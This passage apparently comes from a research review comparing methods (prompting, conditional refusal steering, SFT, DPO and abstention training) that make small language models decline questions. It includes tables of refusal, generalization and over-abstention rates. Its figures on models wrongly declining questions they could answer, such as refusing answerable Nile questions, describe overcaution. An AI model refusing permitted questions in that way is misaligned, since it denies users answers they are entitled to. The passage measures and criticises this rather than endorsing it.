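Vasisht and colleagues tried a plain instruction, a longer prompt with worked examples and reasoning, conditional steering, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and SFT followed by DPO. The conditional steering added a refusal vector only if the question's activation resembled those of questions about the topic. The table averages results over the four open models they tested with all five methods, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The last column averages the AUROCs implied by each model's generalization and specificity.

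| Method | Declined on the topic itself | Generalization | Specificity | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 78% | 54% | 79% | 0.77 |
| Prompt with examples | 92% | 72% | 67% | 0.83 |
| Conditional steering | 87% | 61% | 86% | 0.84 |
| SFT | 87% | 79% | 69% | 0.83 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63% | 46% | 85% | 0.75 |

On single concepts, SFT, conditional steering and the prompt with examples had almost the same implied AUROC and differed mainly in how readily they declined. Vasisht and colleagues conclude that SFT offers the best trade-off because its generalization and specificity are closest together, but a small gap only means that the cut-off for declining lies near the middle.

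SFT's advantage was its consistency across models. The prompt with examples made Gemma 2 2B decline 98% of the questions it should have declined and 77% of those it should have answered, while the same prompting method made Mistral decline only 41% and 5%. Under SFT, generalization stayed between 76% and 85% in all four models. Steering needed much less data, with 40 questions per concept against 1,920 training examples for SFT. The ranking changed on combinations of concepts, where SFT's specificity fell to 48% and steering showed the smallest gap. Vasisht and colleagues chose the steering strength by trial and error and report one setting for each method, so the results are single points rather than curves.

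Declining a topic is also easier than recognising ignorance. A question's wording determines whether it is about rivers, and the right response is the same for every model. But models differ in whether they know the length of a particular river, and near-identical questions can need opposite responses, as in Zhu and colleagues' static conflict. A model that passes SELECT's test will decline questions about the Nile that it could answer. High scores therefore show that a method can make a model decline questions on a subject it recognises, but they are little evidence that the method could make it decline questions whose answers it doesn't know.

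*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a general test of steering, compared ways to make Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their replies. Prompting scored 0.89 out of 2, the best fine-tuning method 0.74, and the best steering method 0.54.

### How the earlier experiments differ

The next table lists the main training and steering experiments from the earlier sections. "Indirectly" means that the researchers reported coverage or correct answers, from which a reader can estimate over-abstention.

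| Experiment | Source of the known/unknown label | Parameters (billions) | Over-abstention measured | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | One answer per question | 3–13 | Indirectly | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| CRaFT | Repeated answers or answer probabilities, before and after brief training | 7–8 | Indirectly | Instruction, refusal tuning |
| TruthRL | Grades given during training | 7–8 | Indirectly | Two-valued reward, refusal tuning |
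| KARL | Eight attempts during training | 7–8 | Indirectly | Untrained model with an instruction to admit uncertainty |
| CASAL | Ten answers per question | 7–8 | Yes | Other training methods, run-time steering |
| GeoDe | Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 8 | Within a combined score | R-Tuning, other filters |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Facts recalled about each name | 2–9 | In one of three models | Random latents |
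| Lavi and colleagues | Dataset | 8–12 | Yes | Instruction, classifier |
| Hasanov and colleagues | Altered images and questions | 2–7 | Indirectly | Instruction, rejection methods, logit bias |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Six answers per question | 8–12 | Yes | Random direction, two gates |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Dataset | 3–14 | Yes | The model's own margin, another detector |

Hallucination rates from different rows aren't comparable, if only because their questions were labeled differently. Questions that a model got wrong once include many that it half knows, while questions it got wrong at least seven times in ten include very few, so a 30% rate means something different on each set.

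Only four rows include an instruction to abstain as a main comparison, although it matched or beat CRaFT on two of the four test sets above. The models are also small. Kalai and colleagues tested their consistency check on much larger commercial models, but the check changes neither weights nor activations, so their results do not show how training or steering would work at that size.

Wei et al. and Jha et al. tried several abstention rewards, and Lavi et al. tried a range of steering strengths, but each sweep covered only one method. Sadeghi and Becker compared two methods at the same loss of correct answers, but both were forms of steering.
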